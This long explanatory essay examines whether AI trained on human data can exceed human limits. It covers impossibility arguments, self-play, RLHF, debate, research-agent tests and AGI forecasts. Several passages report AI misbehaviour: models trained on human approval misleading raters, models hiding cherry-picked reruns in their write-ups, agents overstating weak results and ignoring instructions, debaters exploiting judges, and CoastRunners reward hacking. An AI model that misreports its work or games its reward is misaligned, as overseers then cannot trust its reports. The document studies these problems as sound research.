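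The engineer's method only had to learn human behaviour, but the labelled strings need not have anything to do with human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies this mismatch as the proof's central flaw. The proof rules out only a method that can learn from any data a computer could quickly generate, which is much harder than learning human behaviour. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some such data are unlearnable.

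Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, shows the flaw in this reasoning by replacing situations and behaviours with photographs and their labels. It would then prove that no program can learn to classify ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, although neural networks were doing this well by 2012. It would also prove that no program can learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

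Van Rooij and colleagues argue that their hypothetical engineer has much better conditions than any real one, so the real task must be at least as hard. But they also made the engineer's task harder by demanding success on arbitrary data, and Guerzhoy points out that their argument therefore supports no conclusion about the real task. He considers whether some part of human behaviour might be unlearnable in the way the proof needs. For example, nobody could learn to predict the messages that a person encrypts with a secret, random key, but a general intelligence isn't expected to do that either.

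Guerzhoy (2026) also argues from evolution, though he does not claim to have proved that learning will succeed. Physical processes on Earth have already produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them were intractable, their appearance would have been an exponentially unlikely accident. This is a good reason to doubt any proof of impossibility, but it is little guide to how quickly people could build such a system, since evolution took billions of years and involved a whole planet.

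Van Rooij and Guest have kept to their position, writing in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. But even a repaired proof would be limited in scope, because the formula rewards only behaviour that a human might have shown. A program would get no credit for finding a better chess move than any person would consider.

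### Does building a mind require a theory of one?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith give a different argument that AGI is impossible in their 2023 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which Rapaport (2023) summarises in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* They argue that the brain is a complex system, and that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software. An emulation would need a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour. They hold that no such model of a complex system is possible, and therefore that AGI is impossible.

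Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex, roughly, if its behaviour depends on much more than its last step or two and if averaging over it loses information. They regard fluid turbulence as one of the simplest cases. They argue that approximate models do not help because the models' errors grow exponentially.

Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, objects that Landgrebe and Smith confuse two meanings of "cannot". Their evidence shows at most that nobody can model complex systems with current mathematics, but their conclusion requires that nobody ever could. To support that stronger claim, they appeal to the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who thought the necessary revolution in mathematics impossible. Rapaport contrasts this with the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. That proof derives a contradiction from the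 assumption that such a program exists, and Landgrebe and Smith offer nothing comparable.

Rapaport also denies that AGI requires a perfect copy of a brain. An emulation does a task in the same way as the original, while a simulation only has to get the same results. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." People themselves act on incomplete models of the world, miss puns and respond badly in emergencies.

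Part of the argument has already been tested on language. Landgrebe and Smith thought no one could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation. By 2023 Rapaport could reply that ChatGPT arguably did so, although he didn't think it understood what it was saying. Its developers couldn't write down a mathematical theory of conversation, but they were still able to build it because they had a great deal of text and a procedure for adjusting parameters.

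### Better than the examples

A system that learns by copying people can surpass them, at least in chess. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on records of chess games. The models trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000 or 1,300 on the Elo scale played better than any of those players. The model with the 1,000 limit reached a rating of about 1,500.

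This happens because players make different mistakes. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move, and the other 60% are spread evenly over six bad ones. A model that copies these frequencies will also play the best move 40% of the time. But developers can make it favour the more common moves by lowering a setting called the temperature, *T*. Each probability *p* then becomes *p*^(1/*T*), and the model rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With a temperature of 1/2, the best move gets 0.4², or 0.16, and each bad one gets 0.1², or 0.01. After rescaling, the best move's probability is 0.16/0.22, or about 73%.

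Lowering the temperature has the opposite effect if many players make the same mistake. In a second position, suppose 50% fall into a trap, 30% find the best move and two other moves get 10% each. The chance that the model plays the best move is then:

| | *T* = 1 (copying) | *T* = 1/2 | *T* = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered mistakes | 40% | 73% | 98% |
| A shared mistake | 30% | 25% | 11% |

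The same thing happens with measurements. If 100 people measure a room, each with a random error of about 5 cm, their average will usually be within a centimetre of the truth. But if all their tape measures read 2 cm too long, the average will be about 2 cm too long. In general, when *n* estimates share an error *b* and have independent errors with variance σ², the expected squared error of their average is *b*² + σ²/*n*, so adding people reduces only the second term.

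Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, which they attribute to a lack of diversity in those games. They also proved that a low temperature can make a model outperform its sources under suitable conditions. Similarly, Goldberg's formulas diagnosed patients more accurately than the clinicians they imitated because they removed each clinician's inconsistency.

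Shared errors are common in science. From the 1920s until 1956, biologists believed that human cells had 48 chromosomes, when the correct number is 46. A language model trained on the textbooks of 1950 would have answered "48" with great confidence, and training it on more of them would have made it more confident. Correcting the error required looking at the cells again.

A model can also outdo each of its sources in breadth. It learns from text by cardiologists, lawyers and number theorists, and could know more overall than any of them even if it were slightly worse than each in their own field. So a model can be broad even if each person it learns from is narrow.

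### Learning without human games

Self-play removes the need for human examples. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, first learned from human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and colleagues described in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself.

AlphaGo Zero used a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who would win. Before each move, the program used the network to explore 1,600 possible continuations, and this search usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. Training then adjusted the network to suggest the moves the search had chosen and to predict who won the game. A better network made the next search better, which provided better moves to learn from. After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo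 Zero played 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee and won them all.

Silver and colleagues also trained a similar network on games by human experts. It predicted human moves better than the network trained by self-play, but lost to it. So in Go, behaving like a human, which van Rooij and colleagues' formula measures, is different from playing well. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard sequences of moves that people had worked out over centuries, and later played its own variations more often.

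People still supplied the rules, the way of scoring a finished game, and the design of the network and the search. They also told the program that a position plays the same if you rotate or reflect the board. None of this is information about which moves are good, but the rules let a computer generate millions of games and determine the winner of each. Roitblat is right that most problems do not come with such rules.

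Self-play without human examples can also produce weaknesses that people can exploit. KataGo, a later program, is far stronger than any person, but Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to search for its mistakes, and that opponent won more than 97% of games against it. KataGo misjudged large groups of stones that formed a ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned to exploit this weakness and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program.

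### Rewards from automatic checkers

Other tasks resemble Go if a program can check the answers. The program can compare a model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, run tests on computer code, or verify a formal proof with a proof checker such as Lean.

In a common form of this training, a model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely, without anyone having to show the model how to find the answer. The size of the adjustment depends on (*r* − *m*)/*d*, where *r* is an answer's reward, *m* is the average reward and *d* is the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, *m* is 0.25 and *d* is about 0.43, so the formula gives about +1.7 for each correct answer and about −0.6 for each wrong one.

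The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method in January 2025 for a model called R1-Zero. Its success rate on a difficult American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during this training, which used no human-written solutions. But the model had already learned from a vast amount of human text, so unlike AlphaGo Zero, it did not start from nothing.

This earlier learning matters because the method needs an occasional success. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 16. Developers can let the model make more attempts or start it on easier problems, but a checker alone won't lead it to an answer it never produces.

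In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and the computer scientist Richard Sutton argue that AI systems are running out of useful human data and should learn mostly from the results of their own actions. They expect this kind of learning to become the main source of progress. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. They propose that systems also learn from real-world measurements, such as a student's exam results or a patient's heart rate.

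Some of these measurements take a long time. AlphaGo Zero played millions of games in three days, but the results of a medical treatment may take years to appear. Someone also has to decide which measurements matter. A lower heart rate is usually good for an anxious patient, but not for one who is losing consciousness.

### Two mathematical problems settled in late 2026

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain problems are, including 3-SAT. Solving 3-SAT is like planning a party for *n* possible guests under conditions that each involve three of them, such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carol", and determining whether any guest list meets every condition. Checking all the lists takes 2ⁿ steps. Researchers had found methods that need only about 1.3ⁿ, but under the hypothesis,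 the base could not get arbitrarily close to 1. The refutation gives a method whose running time eventually grows more slowly than *c*ⁿ for every *c* above 1.

Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a proof checked in Lean. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said that an internal model had found the core algorithm without human input.

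These refutations show how a checker can correct a shared error. Because many researchers had built on the hypothesis, much of the text available to a model presented it as true. Averaging these texts would only have strengthened the assumption. Lean accepts any valid proof, including one that contradicts what experts believe.

The result also weakens the case for van Rooij and colleagues' prediction that learning human behaviour would take astronomical resources, because NP-hardness now gives less reason to expect those resources to grow exponentially. NP-hardness may still rule out fast methods, since nobody has settled whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

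In December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns operators, which move the points of a space while preserving addition and scaling. A rotation about a vertical axis moves most points but keeps every point of the axis on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace. In complex spaces with any finite number of dimensions above one, every operator has an invariant subspace besides the zero point and the whole space. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether the same was true in Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional setting of quantum mechanics. Claude's paper constructs an operator on Hilbert space that has no such subspace.

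*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal Anthropic model found the argument and that the company's researchers confirmed it. A formal version also passed computer proof checkers.

These results contradict Roitblat's prediction. Neither problem had a generally accepted answer for a model to repeat, and specialists had worked on both for years without settling them. He could fairly reply that people had posed both problems precisely, written the papers from which the models learned mathematics, built Lean, and decided that the problems were worth the computing time. But nobody at either company had to know how to solve the problems, or even what the answers would be.

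People could also understand at least one of the discoveries they had missed. Fortnow reports that researchers posted simpler proofs of the model's October result within days.

### Which human limits carry over

Developers' lack of skill at a task does not have to limit the system they build, but a mistake in what they ask for more clearly does. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The developers knew what a race was, but they rewarded the program for the game's score instead of for finishing. The program found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hitting the same targets. Its boat crashed repeatedly, caught fire and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average. A more capable learner would only have found better ways to collect points.

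People's limits also affect which questions a system works on. A program can invent new problems for itself, as AlphaGo Zero did whenever it reached an unfamiliar position, but all of AlphaGo Zero's problems were within Go. The proof checker Lean accepts any valid proof, whether the theorem is dull or important. Developers are unlikely to build a checker for a type of problem nobody has thought of, though a system trained on other problems might still be good at it.

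Shared human errors are most likely to persist where human opinion is the only source of reward. Silver and Sutton warn that a system cannot discover better strategies if the people who rate it do not appreciate them. The team that wanted one system for medicine, law and number theory would face this danger mainly in contract law. If the system drafted an unusual clause that protected the client better than any standard one, the lawyers rating it might mark it down, and the system would learn to stop writing such clauses.

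## What happens where people cannot check the work?

The best remaining case for the argument from human narrowness is that of lawyers who mark down a contract clause that is unusual but better. No program can tell whether a contract, a research plan or a scheme to protect Venice from flooding is good, so developers have to reward whatever human judges approve of. The judges' narrowness could limit a system's ability if they cannot tell good work from excellent work, or steer it in the wrong direction if they consistently prefer something else, such as confident prose.

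### How ratings become a reward

The usual method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. After collecting many thousands of such choices, developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. It gives every answer a score, and training adjusts the scores to fit this formula as closely as possible:

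P(a person prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−*d*))

*d* is A's score minus B's. It should be about 1 if 73% of raters prefer A, and 0 if they are evenly split. Developers then train the original model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for departing too far from its earlier behaviour. Thousands of human choices can thus guide training on millions of answers that nobody reads.

An answer's correctness affects this process only through the raters' choices. Suppose A is a correct medical answer in plain words, and B is a more fluent answer that contains an error. One rater in five knows the subject and always picks A. If the other raters guess at random, A wins 60% of the comparisons. If three quarters of the others pick B because it is more fluent, A wins only 40%.

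Training magnifies the difference. At the ideal balance between reward and penalty, training multiplies the model's original odds of writing A instead of B by e^(*d*/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With even odds at the start and a β of 0.1, a 60% preference for A produces a model that writes A 98% of the time, and a 40% preference produces one that writes A 2% of the time. Raters who guess at random therefore do little harm, but if raters share a bias toward fluent answers, training nearly eliminates a correct answer that is less fluent.

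Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that training on human approval made their models more convincing but no more accurate. After this training, people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming. They had only a few minutes to check each answer, so lack of time probably mattered as much as lack of knowledge.

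*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people's main handicap was lack of knowledge. Participants chose between two statements about a little-known technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules). An AI adviser then argued for one statement, and half the time it had to defend the wrong one. Participants were right 51% of the time before hearing the adviser and 49% afterwards. A more capable adviser may make things worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

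### Two tests of open-ended research

Nobody knows the answer to a research question until someone has done the work, so research is a good place to look for such limits. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a better method for the later stages of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method people had recently invented in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper that introduced it.

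On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods it knew. But its method slowed training, and at similar running times it achieved only 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Newer models that had probably learned about the human method in training did better but still fell short of it, so having the right idea was not the only difficulty.

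Both models' write-ups made their results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will make a useless method look about 1.5 points better than it is. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves.

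In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model is used to. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, a $3,000 budget for using the model, and extra computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading AI conference.

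The agents' two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled those of the human authors. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as findings. Each agent left more than half of its model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, they found much the same faults.

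Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that a machine had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They released the reviews and logs so that others could check their interpretation.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. There is clearly a gap, since AI systems were settling famous mathematical problems within months of these rejections. It is less certain that the gap is growing. Their main evidence is a study by Kirgis and colleagues, which all three also worked on, and a single round of tests cannot show a trend.

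Models are improving at messy work too. In an early trial, AI failed every task that one Epoch researcher tried to hand over to it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models now average 65% on Epoch's marking schemes for work such as graphic design and planning research, although the set of tasks has changed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities needed for AI research are getting harder to measure.

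### Are the judges, the training or the models at fault?

There is no sign in these studies that human judges were an obstacle by failing to recognise good work. Epoch's test had a numerical score, which is a fairly reliable check, and the models failed at the task. In the other study, the graders could explain in detail what was wrong, and the AI reviewers that the agents consulted raised many of the same objections. One agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, and its reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats when they should have started again.

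Some of their faults were easy to check. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, and the agents ignored instructions about how long to spend exploring ideas. These faults are weaknesses of current models and have nothing to do with the limits of human judgement. Fable 5's poor result may also understate what Anthropic can build, because Kirgis and colleagues report that the company deliberately limited that model's abilities in advanced AI research.

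Training probably explains part of the gap, because open-ended work takes so long to grade. With automatic checkers, developers can have a model try each problem 16 times and reward the successes. If they did the same with 1,000 research questions, and an expert needed one day to review each paper, the reviews would take 16,000 working days, or about 64 years for one person.

Kirgis and colleagues think a reliable AI reviewer could speed this up enormously. It is unclear whether their own AI reviewers are reliable, because both papers deserved rejection and the study therefore cannot distinguish reviewers that recognise bad work from reviewers that reject everything. Including some good papers written by people would be a simple way to test this.

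Expert opinion is also inconsistent. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, the conference the original papers were written for, had two committees assess the same set of submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and Kirgis and colleagues report that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Such random disagreement makes learning slower and more expensive. A taste that most reviewers share, such as a preference for familiar methods, is more dangerous because adding reviewers does not cancel it out.

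### Debate before a non-expert judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed letting two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge. They hoped exposing a lie would be easier than defending one, so that a judge who knew much less than the debaters could still decide correctly.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested the idea in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The judges answered questions about stories they could not read, while the debaters could quote from the text. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without help. But they lacked only access to the text, and would have had no trouble understanding it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that the advantage shrinks when judges can see the passage, so some of the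 gain came from debaters finding the right lines.

Carro and colleagues tested a situation closer to the problem of human narrowness, because their judges did not know the subject. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements. About half of the judges had started with a false belief about the topic, and debate evidently corrected some of these beliefs. However, random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and with only about 90 judges, 57.6% is not reliably better than that.

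Combining several judges' votes helped more. When Carro and colleagues did this and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate added nothing. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19, where debate raised accuracy by 6.9% and a single adviser did not raise it.

Training needs far more verdicts than people can supply, so developers would like to use AI judges. Results with these judges conflict. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, from 72% to 48%. Elasky and colleagues gave weaker models a critic's opinion of a stronger model's answers to programming problems and logic puzzles. The weaker models' verdicts improved in three of five pairings.

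In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique produced nearly all the improvement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. All of these problems had known answers, so Elasky and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for something like a contract.

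Debate may also work less well once developers train on the verdicts, because the debaters can learn what persuades the judge. Carro and colleagues cite one study in which such training improved mathematical reasoning but also taught debaters to exploit the judge. But in another, models trained through debate exploited flawed rewards less than models given ordinary training on AI ratings.

### Checkable parts and delayed outcomes

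Another remedy is to split work that people cannot check into smaller parts that they can. In 2021 Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise short passages of a book, then to summarise the summaries until one remained. A rater could judge each step without reading the whole book. For about 5% of books, the final summary was as good as one written by a person.

Small errors add up when there are many parts. If a checker has a 99% chance of being right about each of 100 parts, and the errors are independent, the chance of being right about all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Checking the same claim repeatedly can instead reduce the chance of missing an error. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a person who checks a model's answer in rounds, and bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake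 in checking. If these two problems together let through 20% of false claims in each round, five independent rounds would let through 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But someone who misunderstands the subject may make the same mistake in all five.

The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues ran their experiments competently, and the main agent caught all five false or invented results that its helpers reported. The papers still failed because the agents had chosen poor data and drawn conclusions that the experiments could not support.

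For some tasks, developers can score an answer by waiting to see what happens. A forecaster who gives an event a probability *p* can receive a penalty of (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an average penalty of 0.21 and a forecast of 90% has one of 0.25. The most accurate forecast has the lowest average penalty, so developers can score forecasts without having their own opinion about the event.

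In 2025, Benjamin Turtel and colleagues used real outcomes to train a fairly small language model on questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. The model became at least as accurate as OpenAI's o1, a leading model of the previous year, and its stated probabilities were more reliable. The researchers avoided a long wait by using questions whose outcomes were already known but which the model had not seen.

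Past outcomes are less helpful for judging an action that nobody has tried. If Venice builds a new barrier, no one can observe the same city over the same years without it. Developers also get very little training data from a plan whose effects take twenty years to appear, and by then they may want something different from the plan.

### Would people recognise a competence they could not follow?

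In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Edward Hughes, Michael Dennis and colleagues define a system as open-ended relative to an observer if the observer finds its products both novel and learnable. Suppose the observer has studied the first *t* products and tries to predict a later one, number *T*. The products are novel if, with *t* fixed, the expected error keeps reaching new highs as *T* increases. They are learnable if, with *T* fixed, the expected error falls as the observer studies more of the earlier products, increasing *t*.

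Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find the designs novel but could never learn from them. An aerospace engineering student could find them novel and learn from them, while an alien with far more knowledge might find nothing new. The system is open-ended for the student but not for the mouse or the alien.

By this definition, a system whose work went permanently beyond human understanding would no longer be open-ended for people, however good the work was. This makes sense if the goal is discoveries that people can learn from. But the definition does not limit how competent a system can be, and people may still be able to recognize that competence, just as someone who cannot understand an aircraft's design can see whether it flies.

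People could therefore recognise a competence they could not follow if it had results they could observe, such as cured patients or accurate forecasts. But they would have no way to tell whether a philosophical theory that no human could understand was a great achievement or elaborate nonsense, and they would be right not to take it on trust.

Between these extremes, a system might explain its work well enough for people to catch up, as they did with the 3-SAT result when researchers found simpler proofs. People would have to check the explanation too. Sol and Fable 5 described their training methods in detail, but left out that the methods did little or were not new.

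### Tests made for people

Human limits also affect what tests can detect. Test writers usually keep questions on which experts agree and drop those that no one can answer. Such a test cannot distinguish a system slightly better than the experts from one that is far better. It may also rank a better system below a worse one. If the official answers to five questions in 100 are wrong, a perfect system scores 95%, while a system that gives the same answers as the experts, including their mistakes, scores 100%.

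Comparisons with people can also hide a machine's abilities. Researchers had found that language models did worse than people on sentences with several nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed in 2022 that the people had received training for the task and the models had not. Once he gave large models a short prompt with some examples, they did better than the people.

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf call this kind of error anthropocentric bias. It includes assuming that a machine that fails a test must lack the ability, when the test conditions may be to blame, and dismissing a machine's success only because the machine used a different method from a person.

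Tests designed for people can also make machines look better than they are. A medical exam does not check whether candidates can keep track of a deadline over several days, because nearly all of them can, but the agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues could not do this reliably. Hong and colleagues add that benchmarks tend to contain tasks that are easy to grade.

Even expert graders can confuse good work with work that is easy to follow. The original authors gave the agents' papers 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity. Obscure writing is a fault in a paper that people have to use, and the poor data and reasoning alone justified rejection. But if such grades were used as a reward, a system could lose marks for a correct result that its readers found difficult. Developers could reduce this risk by scoring correctness and clarity separately, as long as the graders could check correctness.

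## How does the dispute change forecasts of AGI?

People already disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra is an AGI, so a forecast of when AGI will arrive means little unless the forecaster defines AGI. Two people who expect the same machines in the same years can name dates decades apart if they define AGI differently. People also give very different dates for what seems to be the same event, depending on the wording of the question.

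### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report a survey from October 2023 of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. Of these, 1,714 estimated when machines working without human help could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another 774 answers concerned when machines could do the same for every occupation. Averaging the individual forecasts gave these dates:

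| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

The forecast dates for tasks and occupations should be close together. An occupation consists of tasks, including deciding what to do next, so a machine that was better at every task would also be better at every job. If anything, occupations should come first, because some tasks, such as settling a quarrel between one's own children, belong to no occupation. Grace and colleagues also told respondents in both cases to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore work such as jury service where being human is an advantage in itself.

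*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a similar gap in a 2016 survey. Researchers gave a 50% chance that all occupations would be automatable within 122 years, far later than their estimate for tasks.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, people had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. In a preprint of the survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that people may have considered physical work only when thinking about occupations, or may have answered about adoption despite the instructions.

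The last explanation is plausible because a review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), makes the same mistake. It describes the estimate for occupations as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey told respondents to disregard deployment.

A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half the researchers gave a year for each stated probability, and the other half gave a probability for each stated year. For machines better than humans at every task, the first group put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

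### Newer surveys and panels

These dates are now mostly of historical interest, because the researchers gave them before reasoning models existed. The most recent large panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, economists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

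The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. It is easy to read this as an even chance of AGI by 2050, but 80% of 50% is only 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The experts put 50% at 2050 and 75% at 2065, so this would be in about 2057. (The calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate answers.)

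*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that an earlier report from this panel presented estimates of opinion as probabilities. Panellists had estimated what share of the panel would later choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of progress by 2030. Someone who was certain of slow progress, but expected only 70% of colleagues to call it slow, would have answered 70%, and the report would have presented this as a 70% chance of slow progress. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report. The newer question about AGI avoids this mistake by asking for the chance that more than half the panel will agree, though the answers still depend on expected opinion as well as expected technology.

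Forecasts of AGI depend on who answers the survey. Epoch AI reports on 421 people who took an online survey about AI progress in 2025. The survey used Grace and colleagues' definition for tasks, yet half of the respondents expected such machines by 2030, 17 years earlier than the researchers surveyed in 2023. Most had found the survey through social media or a newsletter about AI, so they were probably more interested in rapid progress than researchers in general. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the same answers as dates for machines better at every *cognitive* task, a narrower definition that leaves out plumbing and nursing.

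Some forecasters avoid the word AGI and predict when a narrower event will happen. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company will have an "automated coder", meaning that it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed down. A company would prefer this system, with no human researchers, to a team of the world's best researchers without AI. The system might still be unable to draft a sound contract or wire a house, so AGI could come much later even if this forecast is right.

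At the other extreme, the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, complains that the report doesn't define AGI, so nobody will know how to score the prediction. Benaich does score his predictions each year, and judged that two of the previous ten came true, five partly came true and three failed.

### Public questions with different criteria

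Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two long-running questions about AGI with precise criteria. The easier one, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a single system that can pass a text-based Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder one requires a system that can pass a two-hour Turing test, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems, and assemble a detailed model car. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, participants in this Turing test can exchange images and audio as well as text, and the judges try to expose the machine.

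In the second half of 2026, the median dates on Metaculus were September 2027 for the easier question and November 2030 for the harder one. About a year earlier, they had been October 2027 and June 2033. In 2023, The Decoder reported that forecasters expected the easier version in January 2026.

The easier system was still forecast to be a year away even as AI was settling famous mathematical problems, partly because the criteria date from 2020. They allow fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and a model trained on much of the internet was probably trained on more. The Turing test criterion refers to the Loebner Prize, a contest last held in 2019. The forecast date therefore depends partly on when someone will stage the right test and how strictly Metaculus will apply the rules.

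80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the harder question for being both too strict and too loose. Assembling the model car requires robotics, which an AI would not need for remote office work. But a system could meet all the criteria and still be unable to carry out a long project or have an original scientific idea, so it might not be able to do most remote jobs.

In a 2022 tournament, forecasters estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave it 1% and specialists 9%. The question is easy to score because someone can ask Bostrom, but forecasters have to predict his standards for AGI as well as progress in AI.

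### Legg, Hassabis and LeCun

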